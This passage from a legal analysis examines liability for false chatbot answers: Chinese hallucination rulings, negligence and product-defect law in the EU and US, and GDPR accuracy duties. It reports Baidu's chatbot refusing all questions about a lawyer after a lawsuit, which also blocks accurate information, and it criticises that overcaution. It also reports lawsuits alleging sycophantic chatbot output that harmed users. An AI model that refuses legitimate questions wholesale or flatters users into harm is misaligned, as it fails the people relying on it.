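The judges then had to decide whether Liang needed to prove fault. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI describe what such companies supply as a "service". The judges concluded that product liability, which is strict, did not apply, and used the general fault rule in article 1165 of the Civil Code. According to Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the judges reasoned that generative AI has no specific purpose and that nobody can practically test it against a quality standard. They also thought that the company could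 not properly foresee or control the output, that such output is not normally very dangerous, and that strict liability could burden providers unreasonably.

The argument about testing is weak. Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience measure how often models give false answers, and the judges went on to require that a provider's service be as reliable as the market average, which nobody can apply without measuring reliability. The argument about purpose is better, at least for a chatbot that will discuss anything, but it would not obviously cover one that a pharmacy uses to answer questions about medicines.

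### Three duties of care

The judges divided the provider's duty of care into three parts:

| Duty | What a provider must do | What this provider had done |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Review strictly for toxic, harmful or unlawful content | Not at issue, because the answer was only inaccurate |
| Disclosure of limits | Tell users conspicuously that AI wrote the answer and that it may be wrong, with specific warnings where a question concerns someone's safety or property | Put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
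| Accuracy | Use the industry's standard technical measures and reach the market's average reliability | Completed the required security filings and showed that it used several layers of safeguards |

The judges found that the provider had met its duties and was not at fault. They also found no actual harm, since the false information had not affected any of Liang's later decisions. He would therefore have lost even if the provider had been careless.

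The accuracy duty comes from article 4(5) of the interim measures, which requires "effective measures" to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The judges read this as a duty to make an effort rather than to guarantee a result. The drafting history supports this reading, because an April 2023 draft said that generated content should be true and accurate, and the final version dropped that requirement. The judges also thought that current technology could not check every answer to every possible question.

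Article 4 is stricter about some other falsehoods. It bans "false and harmful information" along with other illegal content, and it forbids providers to endanger people's health or infringe their reputation. It also ties the accuracy measures to the type of service, which fits the judges' remark that providers in healthcare, counseling or emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users. The judges did not need to explain those steps to decide Liang's case.

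Setting the ordinary standard at the market average may excuse a company whose whole industry is careless, though it lets judges simply compare the company with its competitors. In an American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned the crews about. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time. The court still held the owner liable, because radios were cheap and useful and an industry cannot set its own standard of care.

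### Why Moffatt could rely on a chatbot and Liang could not

The Hangzhou judges' remarks on reliance seem to conflict with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a customer recovered money after relying on an airline chatbot. If probabilistic output could never justify reliance, customers could not trust any chatbot built on a language model.

The two results are compatible given who was answering and about what. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which Air Canada knew and controlled. Liang's provider had no special knowledge of the university, and its chatbot was meant to answer questions on any subject, not to offer compensation. A promise of 100,000 yuan for a mistake about a campus was also much less plausible than a bereavement discount.

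If the university's own chatbot had invented the campus, and Liang had paid for a train ticket and a hotel to visit it, he would have relied on the organization that knew the truth and lost money as a result. The Hangzhou court's reasoning about a general-purpose chatbot would be a poor guide to that case.

### The Nanjing case

In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (October 2026), Cai counted two Chinese rulings among four recent hallucination cases. One is the Hangzhou ruling, and the other is most likely the case that the lawyer Li Xiaoliang won against the search company Baidu in Nanjing.

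NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), a Red Star News report on the case, describes how Baidu's search suggestions linked Li's name with prison in September 2024. On 30 September, when asked how long Li's sentence was, Baidu's AI answered that he had been sentenced to three years for causing an explosion. A photograph of Li in his lawyer's robe appeared next to the answer, which linked to a judgment about a defendant with the same name. Baidu's AI had correctly replied to a similar question that Li was still practising and that nothing indicated he had been in prison.

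Li had sent Baidu a lawyer's letter on 27 September and complained through several other channels. The false answer is dated three days later, though the letter may have dealt mainly with the search suggestions. He then sued and, according to Legal Daily's *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), asked for an apology at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost income and further damages for distress.

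Baidu argued that the hallucination was unforeseeable, that the technology was at an early stage and that the law should treat a technology supplier as neutral. It also blamed Li's prompt, which asked about a criminal sentence. Li replied that he had only clicked on questions Baidu suggested. If so, Baidu had supplied the false premise as well as the false answer.

The trial court found Baidu at fault, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling. CFi.CN reports that the appeal judges regarded Baidu as the producer and publisher of the answer because it had actively combined and processed information and displayed it to the public. In their view, Baidu therefore had a higher duty to review content and prevent risks. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the court did not impose strict liability.

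Baidu defines the harm too narrowly in its argument about foreseeability. Many people in China share a name, so a system that matches names to court judgments will sometimes pick the wrong person, even if Baidu did not foresee this particular mix-up. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted in Legal Daily, goes further. He thinks the question is whether the company took the precautions it owed, and that foreseeing the harm is not decisive. He considers criminal accusations a high-risk type of content that a company can screen in advance. Other experts suggested that claims about crimes should come from authoritative databases or be confirmed by several sources.

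Li won a written apology but no money. The court took into account that AI was still developing and that Baidu had tried to fix the problem. The first reason is an odd one to consider when choosing a remedy, because the state of the technology helps to decide whether a company was careless but does not reduce the victim's loss.

Baidu did not apologize within the ten days allowed, so Li had to have the judgment enforced. By 22 September 2026 he had received an apology that described hallucinations as hard to avoid worldwide. Baidu has applied for a retrial. Red Star News tested Baidu's chatbot and confirmed that it had stopped answering questions about "lawyer Li Xiaoliang". This prevents the false accusation but also blocks accurate information about Li, who is considering another lawsuit over the change.

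The Hangzhou and Nanjing courts applied the same fault rule but expected different amounts of care. A wrong answer about a campus caused Liang no loss, but an accusation of a serious crime can end a lawyer's career. Li had also complained before he sued, and Baidu could have compared the names and occupations in its source with Li's.

### China's national rule

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they guide courts in applying existing law and do not create new law. Liability requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider, among other factors, how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the company did to prevent harm, and how far it could foresee and control the risk. Sun Haoliang, a law professor, adds in Legal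 Daily's *规则转译* (2026) that medical and financial uses raise the provider's duty of care without making liability strict.

The provisions apply a rule for internet platforms to generated content that infringes personality rights such as reputation. A provider that receives proper notice must promptly take the necessary measures or be liable for the harm. According to Sun, the notice need not include a web address, because no page holds the content before the model generates it, and the measures can include blocking certain prompts. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a court official who explained that providers cannot predict what users will type or screen every answer, but can act once somebody complains.

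This treats a provider rather like a host, whereas the Nanjing judges had called Baidu a producer and publisher. A company in Baidu's position could now argue that it had no duty before the first complaint. But the Supreme People's Court's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article on how the provisions came about, reports that judges may still hold a provider liable without notice if it ignored an obvious infringement.

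The provisions also help claimants who cannot inspect the system. If a company refuses without good reason to produce relevant records it holds, the court may presume that the claimant's account of them is true. That could matter more in practice than the definition of fault, since the defendant usually holds the test results and logs that would prove carelessness.

Users can also be at fault. Another court in Hangzhou ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for publishing an AI-written article that falsely presented an unrelated firm as an important subsidiary of a well-known company. CFi.CN reports that he knew the text came from AI and might be wrong, but neither checked it nor labelled it clearly.

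### Ayres and Balkin: agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that courts should judge AI by objective standards, which assess conduct rather than state of mind. Rules on deceit or actual malice depend on what someone knew or intended. Current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a company might escape such rules by giving an employee's work to a program.

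Ayres and Balkin therefore compare an AI program to an agent that acts for other people and creates risks. The law could presume that such an agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability. Since a program cannot pay damages, these standards would in practice bind the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. Ayres and Balkin also argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

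That last principle would change the reasoning in Liang's case. An admissions adviser who invented a campus and insisted it existed when a student objected would plainly be careless. If the chatbot had to meet the same standard, Liang could prove a breach by producing the transcript. The Hangzhou judges instead examined the provider's general precautions and found them adequate.

Comparing a chatbot with a human is also difficult. A careful adviser answers a few dozen questions a day and can look up each one, while a chatbot may answer millions, most of them correctly and for free. Judging each answer by the adviser's standard would make almost every error careless, which comes close to strict liability. Comparing a chatbot with other chatbots avoids this problem but lets the industry set the standard. A chatbot's lack of intentions does not settle which comparison to choose, or even whether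 to prefer negligence to strict liability, since both forms of liability are objective.

Ayres and Balkin also argue that the actual malice rule protects people from being too frightened of lawsuits to speak, and that a program cannot be frightened. They are right about the program, but the company behind it can be frightened, as Baidu's silence about Li suggests. A rule that makes companies pay for carelessness should therefore count unnecessary refusals as a harm.

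### How a court could price care

*United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) offers a way of weighing such costs. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee who should have been on board was away. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided *The T.J. Hooper*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

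B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the fair comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the harm it would prevent.

Suppose Ana's pharmacy receives 50,000 questions a year about combining medicines. Tests show that one answer in 500, or 100 a year, wrongly calls a dangerous combination safe. One in 20 of these wrong answers puts somebody in hospital, at an average cost of 12,000 euros in treatment, lost wages and pain. The expected harm is 5 × 12,000 = 60,000 euros a year.

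The pharmacy could have software check each answer against a database of drug interactions, which would prevent 80% of the harm. It could then also pay a pharmacist two euros for each answer reviewed:

| Precaution | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Careless to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | €15,000 | €48,000 | Yes |
| Pharmacist also reviews all 50,000 answers | €100,000 | At most €12,000 | No |
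| Pharmacist also reviews only the 2,000 riskiest answers | €4,000 | €8,000 | Yes |

The pharmacy does not have to take every precaution that would make its chatbot safer. But it can't defend itself by pointing out that full human review is too expensive, because a cheaper check was available.

The database check is worth its cost if more than one answer in 1,600 is dangerously wrong. A pharmacy that has never tested its chatbot cannot know whether its error rate is that high, and a court might reasonably hold the lack of testing against it. If the questions were about opening hours, and each wrong answer cost a customer two euros, 100 errors a year would cause only 200 euros of harm, and almost no check would be worth its cost. This difference in harm also supports the Hangzhou judges' distinction between ordinary and medical uses.

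Judges rarely do such sums, because they seldom have reliable figures and many dislike putting a price on an injury that one person suffers so that another can save money. The pharmacy would also have to include less visible harms. If it made the chatbot refuse all questions about medicines, it would save the price of the database, but a customer with a question at midnight might guess the answer.

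### Ana's hospital stay

In part (b), the chatbot tells Ana that her medicine is safe to take with her other tablets. A pharmacy that invites customers to ask about medicines almost certainly owes them a duty of care. Her injury was also foreseeable.

On the invented figures, the pharmacy breached its duty if it left out the database check. Ana must also prove that the check would probably have protected her. She can usually do so if it catches 80% of dangerous answers, unless the database did not contain her combination. She would have more trouble if she complained only that the warning should have been larger, because the pharmacy could reply that few customers read warnings and that she would have taken the tablets anyway. She also needs medical evidence that the combination, rather than her illness, put her in hospital.

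The notice "AI can make mistakes" would not help the pharmacy much under the Hangzhou court's approach, which requires specific warnings for questions about personal safety. A better defence is that Ana ignored Dr Berg's advice against the medicine, which may count as carelessness and reduce the award. That defence would be weaker if the chatbot had already told her that Dr Berg was a fraud, because the pharmacy would be blaming her for believing its own chatbot.

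A claim against the developer is harder because the company supplied a general-purpose model and may never have known that a pharmacy was using it for medical advice. Ana's case would be stronger if the developer marketed the model to pharmacies, or knew from its own tests that the model often approved dangerous combinations and did not tell its customers. She would need the developer's internal records to prove either point, but she might not need them under strict product liability, if the law treats the chatbot as a product.

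## Defect: whether a false answer can make a product faulty

If the law treats the pharmacy's chatbot as a product, Ana may not have to prove that anyone was careless. Product liability is largely strict in the European Union and the United States, so the maker of a faulty kettle is liable for burns even if it tested the kettle carefully. Product liability also extends to the developer, because a manufacturer can be liable to people it has no contract with. The label matters less in Canada, where product liability depends on negligence, as Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* explains.

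Ana would have to show that software is a product and that the fault lies in the software, not just in the information it gave her. The Hangzhou court did not reach the second point, because it classified generative AI as a service.

### Three kinds of defect

O'Neill and Damsky (2025), in *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products*, list three kinds of defect that American courts recognize:

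- A manufacturing defect makes one item worse than its own design, like a kettle with a loose wire.
- A design defect affects every item, like a kettle whose handle always gets too hot.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction.

A false answer is rarely a manufacturing defect, because a model that invents an answer is normally working as its developer built it. The investor newsletter scenarica, in *the warning label*, also points out that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so there is no intended answer for the false one to depart from. Torys suggests that incorrect output could lead to a manufacturing claim, which seems right only if something went wrong in production, such as half of the pharmacy's drug database failing to upload.

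The newsletter concludes that these lawsuits, unlike earlier cases about identical cars and tablets, will be about how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers. The contrast is overdrawn, because courts have long dealt with medicines that harm one patient in thousands. But a court would probably learn more from the developer's logs of similar conversations than from Ana's transcript alone.

American courts judge a design by one of two tests, or by a mixture of them. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. As people hear more about chatbots' false answers, they expect less safety, which makes a defect harder to prove under this test. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable manufacturer could have made the product safer without making it much less useful or far too expensive.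 The claimant usually has to identify a feasible alternative design.

O'Neill and Damsky think strict liability helps claimants because it moves attention from the company's conduct to the product. The risk-utility test reduces that advantage because it depends on what a reasonable manufacturer should have known and resembles Learned Hand's comparison of costs in negligence cases. California, where many of the lawsuits against OpenAI are pending, is more favorable to claimants, who can often choose between the tests. If they choose risk-utility and show that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

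### A mushroom guide and a horseradish poultice

In 1988, two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought the books from a British company and neither written nor edited them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not.

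The judges feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The readers proposed limiting this liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. The judges also refused to require a warning about inaccuracies, since Putnam could not have written one without checking the facts first.

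The readers' best argument was that courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, including one that left out the highest ground near a landing site. The judges compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that can injure someone by leading them over a cliff. They compared the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also be like a compass if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

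A chatbot can resemble either the compass or the book. A pharmacy's tool for checking drug combinations is meant to give a definite result, as a compass is, while a general-purpose chatbot giving life advice is closer to the book. *Winter* also protects a developer less well than it protected Putnam. Putnam had published somebody else's text, so the readers could at least have tried to sue the authors, but if a model invents an answer, there is no other author to sue.

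The main European ruling concerns an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only the medium. The advice did not concern the presentation or use of the newspaper itself, so it was not one of the newspaper's characteristics. The reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

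This reasoning fits a newspaper better than a chatbot. Bad advice in a newspaper does not make the physical paper worse, but a chatbot's whole function is to produce answers, and its tendency to produce false ones comes from its design.

### Software and information in the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the law behind *Krone* for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Ana needs her country to have done so, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If her country is late, a judge would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

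The start date is harder to apply to a chatbot already on the market. The old rules continue to cover it unless a substantial modification, which can be a software update, makes it a new product. Where product safety rules set no threshold, an update counts only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. The update must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. If the pharmacy launched its chatbot in November 2026 and has only made it more accurate since, the chatbot might stay under the old directive, which never mentioned software.

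Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a customer's phone or on a distant server, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers are part of the product. According to the preamble, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, but the preamble's examples do not include text that a program generates.

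A developer could argue that Ana, like the horseradish reader, was hurt by believing a sentence. It would be odd if the developer were strictly liable for a sentence on a chat screen but not for the same sentence in an e-book. Ana could reply that the preamble lists a continuous supply of traffic data as a possible component of a navigation system. Traffic data is information, yet wrong data could make the whole system defective. The preamble also provides that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

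Ana has the better argument if the model made up the answer. Her case is weaker if the chatbot accurately quoted a faulty leaflet, because then it only passed on someone else's information, as the newspaper did. The Court of Justice will probably have to decide how to distinguish the two situations.

The directive also limits which losses count:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Ana's hospital costs and lost wages | Yes |
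| Her pain | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| The 400 euros she expected back | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Dr Berg's damaged reputation | No |
| A medically recognized depression that the accusation causes Dr Berg | Possibly, as a personal injury |
| Family photos that an AI agent deletes from Ana's computer | Yes, unless she can restore them for free |
| Stock records that an AI agent deletes from the pharmacy's computer | No, because the data is for professional use |

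American courts make a similar distinction. O'Neill and Damsky explain that a claimant without physical injury or property damage usually has to rely on contract law. Moffatt, who lost money, and Walters, who complained of harm to his reputation, would therefore have gained nothing from calling the chatbot defective.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover disclosure of evidence and the burden of proof in claims based on fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. EU product law therefore helps Ana obtain evidence if a chatbot harms her health, but if she loses her savings because of it, she has to rely on whatever help national law offers.

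### Proving a defect from the outside

Ana still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents, so a judge could ask the developer to count how often similar questions received a dangerous answer. The judge can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting access to hearings. The company can also request evidence from Ana, such as her chat history.

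The court must presume that the product is defective if the company does not disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The preamble's example of a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A fluent but wrong answer about tablets is a less obvious malfunction, because the company can reply that even good chatbots make mistakes.

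Another presumption may help more in AI cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Ana only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works, or even why its complexity makes proof difficult. This would help her most in a country like Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced of a fact. It would help less in Ireland, where a fact already only has to be more likely than not. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

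### *Garcia*: the app and the ideas in it

American courts disagree about whether software is a product. O'Neill and Damsky list six states where courts have treated it as one, but some of their examples are weak. The Florida example, from a case about the dating app Grindr, is a recommendation that the court never adopted. Others concern ride-hailing apps, which mainly match passengers with drivers rather than answer questions.

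The best-known chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. She sued the company and Google in October 2024. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way to report problems, and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. Conway accepted that the conversations might have caused the harm, but reasoned that the alleged defects had made those conversations possible.

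She relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver, who then hit someone. The distinction is easy to apply there, because the app could have distracted the driver whatever words it displayed. It is much harder to apply to Ana, because the words themselves injured her. Ana could call the missing database check a design defect, but the developer would answer that her complaint is really about a sentence, and that the *Winter* judges refused to let readers reintroduce a rejected duty under a new name.

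Ana could reply that a publisher checks facts before it prints a book, whereas a database check is part of the software and runs every time someone asks a question, so leaving it out looks much more like a design choice. But if every false sentence proved that a filter was missing, the exception for ideas would have no effect. A court could avoid this by requiring claimants to name a specific safeguard and show that it works on questions like theirs.

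No appeal court has reviewed Conway's distinction. In July 2025 she refused to allow an early appeal, according to National Law Review. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court then dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the agreement "in principle" also covered other families' lawsuits. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents *Garcia* as confirmation that American courts are extending design-based claims to AI, but one trial judge's view of a complaint is weak support for that conclusion.

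Other cases could test the distinction on false statements. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court considered a request to coordinate several lawsuits against OpenAI. National Law Review reports that the claimants blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" and a lack of safety features for harm to their mental health and physical safety. In a federal case, ChatGPT allegedly told a man that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. He later killed her and himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the case can continue, but the dispute was about a parallel state lawsuit, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

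Two newer lawsuits are closer to Ana's situation. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, says ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). In the newsletter's summary of his complaint, Winters described tenderness in his groin and asked whether he should go to the hospital, and ChatGPT told him the tenderness was very likely a minor part of his existing condition. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine.

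Both lawsuits accuse OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports of Winters's case. The label "defect" suits a schedule for reducing medicine better than "misrepresentation" does, because a schedule is an instruction and so is neither true nor false. Under product law, the parents would have to show that ChatGPT was unsafe, but not that it told their daughter anything untrue.

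In September 2025, Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would settle whether AI is a product. According to the newsletter, it would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law, but it has not left the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes most technology-specific laws. He argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, that large companies tend to shape the rules, and that general law already offers redress for harm. But general law has been slow to settle how product liability applies to software. The Ninth Circuit raised the question in 1991, and trial judges still disagree about it.

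### Can an unavoidable error be a defect?

A developer might argue that a false answer can't be a defect because nobody can build a language model that is always right, and it could cite the statistical reasons for expecting some errors. American law accepts that some useful products are unavoidably unsafe. The classic example is the early rabies vaccine, which could have very serious side effects but protected people from a fatal disease. Such a product is not defective if its makers prepare it properly and warn of the risk.

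However, a company can design a product to prevent errors that the underlying model would inevitably make. The pharmacy could stop its chatbot from answering questions about tablets. The main question is how much usefulness a company must give up to prevent an error, and tests of alternative designs give some idea of the amount.

The simplest alternative is a model that declines to answer when it is unsure. In 2025 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions chosen to be difficult:

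| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Over 1,000 questions, the second model would give 490 fewer wrong answers and only 20 fewer right ones. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining to answer. Even so, it would be hard to defend the first design as more useful. Both models are old, but Artificial Analysis's test from October 2026 shows that hallucination rates still differ widely, even between models from the same company.

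Retrieval, in which a tool consults documents before answering, also reduces errors. In the 2025 article on legal research tools, GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated in 43% of its answers, about ten percentage points more than the worst tool with retrieval. But an injured person could not assume that retrieval would have prevented their particular error.

A separate program can also check a model's finished answer against sources. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a program that splits a long answer into individual claims and searches the web for each. It agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found the program right in 76. It cost less than a twentieth as much as the raters. Automatic checking was therefore already feasible and fairly cheap, although it made mistakes.

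None of these tests covered drug combinations. Ana's expert would have to test the alternative design on questions like hers and count both the dangerous answers it prevents and the useful answers it loses.

National Law Review reports that developers may also argue that the usual analysis does not fit, because nobody can trace an output to a particular piece of programming. This would be a problem for a claimant who had to find the faulty number inside the model. But a claimant who proposes an added check doesn't need to find it, just as a passenger can complain about a missing seat belt without explaining why the driver lost control.

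The newsletter suggests that developers will themselves prove that a better design was feasible when they release a model with a better safety score. But the score only shows what was feasible when the new model came out, which may be long after the injury. American federal courts generally exclude later improvements as evidence of a defect, though they can admit them if the company disputes feasibility. California's courts are more willing to hear such evidence in strict liability cases. Under the EU directive, a better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective. A claimant would do better to compare the chatbot with others that were available on the day of the injury.

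The directive contains a state-of-the-art defence, but a company that uses it has to prove that even the most advanced knowledge available would not have revealed the defect. Showing that the defect was unavoidable is not enough. Developers publish their own error rates, so they can hardly argue that false answers in general were undiscoverable. The test covers the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so the maker of an online chatbot has to keep up with research after the launch. The defence could still succeed if, for example, the chatbot approved a combination of tablets that nobody yet knew was dangerous. Member states can exclude the defence for certain types of product.

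### Better incentives or less speech?

In a 2024 article, the American law professor Catherine Sharkey argued for applying product liability to AI, using medical products as a model. Regulators examine these products before they go on sale, and courts hear claims when the products injure people. The lawsuits can reveal risks that the regulator missed and so help it improve its rules. The model is attractive for technology that keeps changing after its release, but it works only if the lawsuits bring information to light. A case that settles early, as *Garcia* did, may reveal very little.

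The main objection in the United States concerns free speech. FIRE, a free-speech organization, supported Character Technologies' attempt to appeal early. It warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without First Amendment protection for AI output, the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems provide, and litigants could use the courts to force developers to remove ideas they dislike.

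Conway left the free-speech question open, although O'Neill and Damsky write that she rejected the argument. She held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The companies had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything.

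FIRE's concern is serious where a chatbot discusses politics or religion, because a jury could punish an unpopular opinion by calling it a design defect. It is less convincing where a chatbot gives advice about medication. Pharmacists are already liable for bad advice, though generally only if they were careless, and few people would call that censorship. Strict liability applies even without carelessness, so a developer facing it might block health questions altogether, including those its chatbot answers well. Requiring claimants to identify a workable safeguard would reduce this risk, but it would also make the claim more like negligence.

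### Ana's hospital stay under product law

Suppose Ana took the dangerous combination in an EU country that has adopted the directive, and the pharmacy launched its chatbot in January 2027. If the pharmacy put its own name on the chatbot, it counts as the manufacturer even though it bought the model from a developer. The developer is also liable if its model is a defective component, in which case Ana can claim the full amount from either company. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the pharmacy's design or instructions, for example because the pharmacy switched off the model's built-in drug check.

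If the chatbot had no database check, Ana would also have a good case in negligence. Product law would mainly help her obtain evidence and prove her claim.

The two labels can lead to different results if the pharmacy installed the check. In the negligence example, the check missed about a fifth of the dangerous answers. If a pharmacist also reviewed the riskiest answers and Ana's still reached her, the pharmacy probably took reasonable care, and her negligence claim would fail. Under the directive, the judge would instead ask what safety the public can expect from a pharmacy's chatbot. If an ordinary package leaflet warned against the combination, Ana could argue convincingly that the chatbot should not have called it safe.

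The pharmacy could still ask for a lower award because Ana ignored Dr Berg's advice. It could also argue that the false answer was only information, like the horseradish column. If the court accepted that second argument, Ana would have to prove carelessness after all.

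## Inaccuracy: the duty in data protection and AI regulation

Product liability does not protect Dr Berg's reputation, but data protection law might. It treats a false statement about a person as inaccurate data, which the company responsible has to correct or delete. The duty lasts as long as the company uses the data, and a regulator can enforce it even if nobody lost money or believed the statement. The EU's AI Act also requires some systems to be accurate, but "accuracy" there means how well a system performs overall, not whether a particular answer is true.

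### What the accuracy principle requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. In the Munich court's view, it therefore did not cover the publishers' claims against Google. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data.

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in certain cases, for example if the controller used the data unlawfully, although freedom of expression can outweigh this right. The controller normally has a month to respond to a request.

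The principle requires only "reasonable" steps, and one false answer does not prove that the controller failed to take them. Inaccuracy resembles negligence in this respect. But a negligence claim concerns a past injury, whereas the duty of accuracy is ongoing, so a controller that has done enough so far must act again when somebody reports an error.

A regulator can order a controller to comply without proving fault. However, the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, explains that the EU's Court of Justice allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, though a company can be fined even if it did not realize it was breaking the law. The maximum fine for breaching the accuracy principle is 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

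### Does a generated sentence count as data?

If a bank has the wrong birth date for a customer, an employee can find the entry and change it, but a chatbot that gives a wrong birth date may have no such entry to change.

Jansen and Meyerdierks argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that a false output about an identifiable person is personal data if it appears factual, but not if it appears fictional. A chatbot's claim that the regulator struck off Dr Berg would count, but a story in which Dr Berg fights a dragon would not. This seems sensible. The right to correction exists for false information, so it would make no sense to exclude factual claims just because they are false.

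It is harder to say whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores none, so people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said the answer depends on the model, because personal data learned in training can sometimes be extracted. On the Hamburg view, Dr Berg could demand that a company stop the false answer and delete stored copies of it. If the model contains data about Dr Berg, the company might also have to change the model.

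Accuracy also depends on what the controller uses the data for. An old address is accurate in a record of where somebody lived in 2010, but inaccurate as a delivery address today. OpenAI told the Garante that ChatGPT was not meant to be an accurate source of information. A task force of European authorities partly accepted this in 2024. It found that OpenAI processed data to train its model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but that users would probably take the answers as accurate. OpenAI should therefore explain how unreliable the output is, but doing so does not release it from the accuracy principle.

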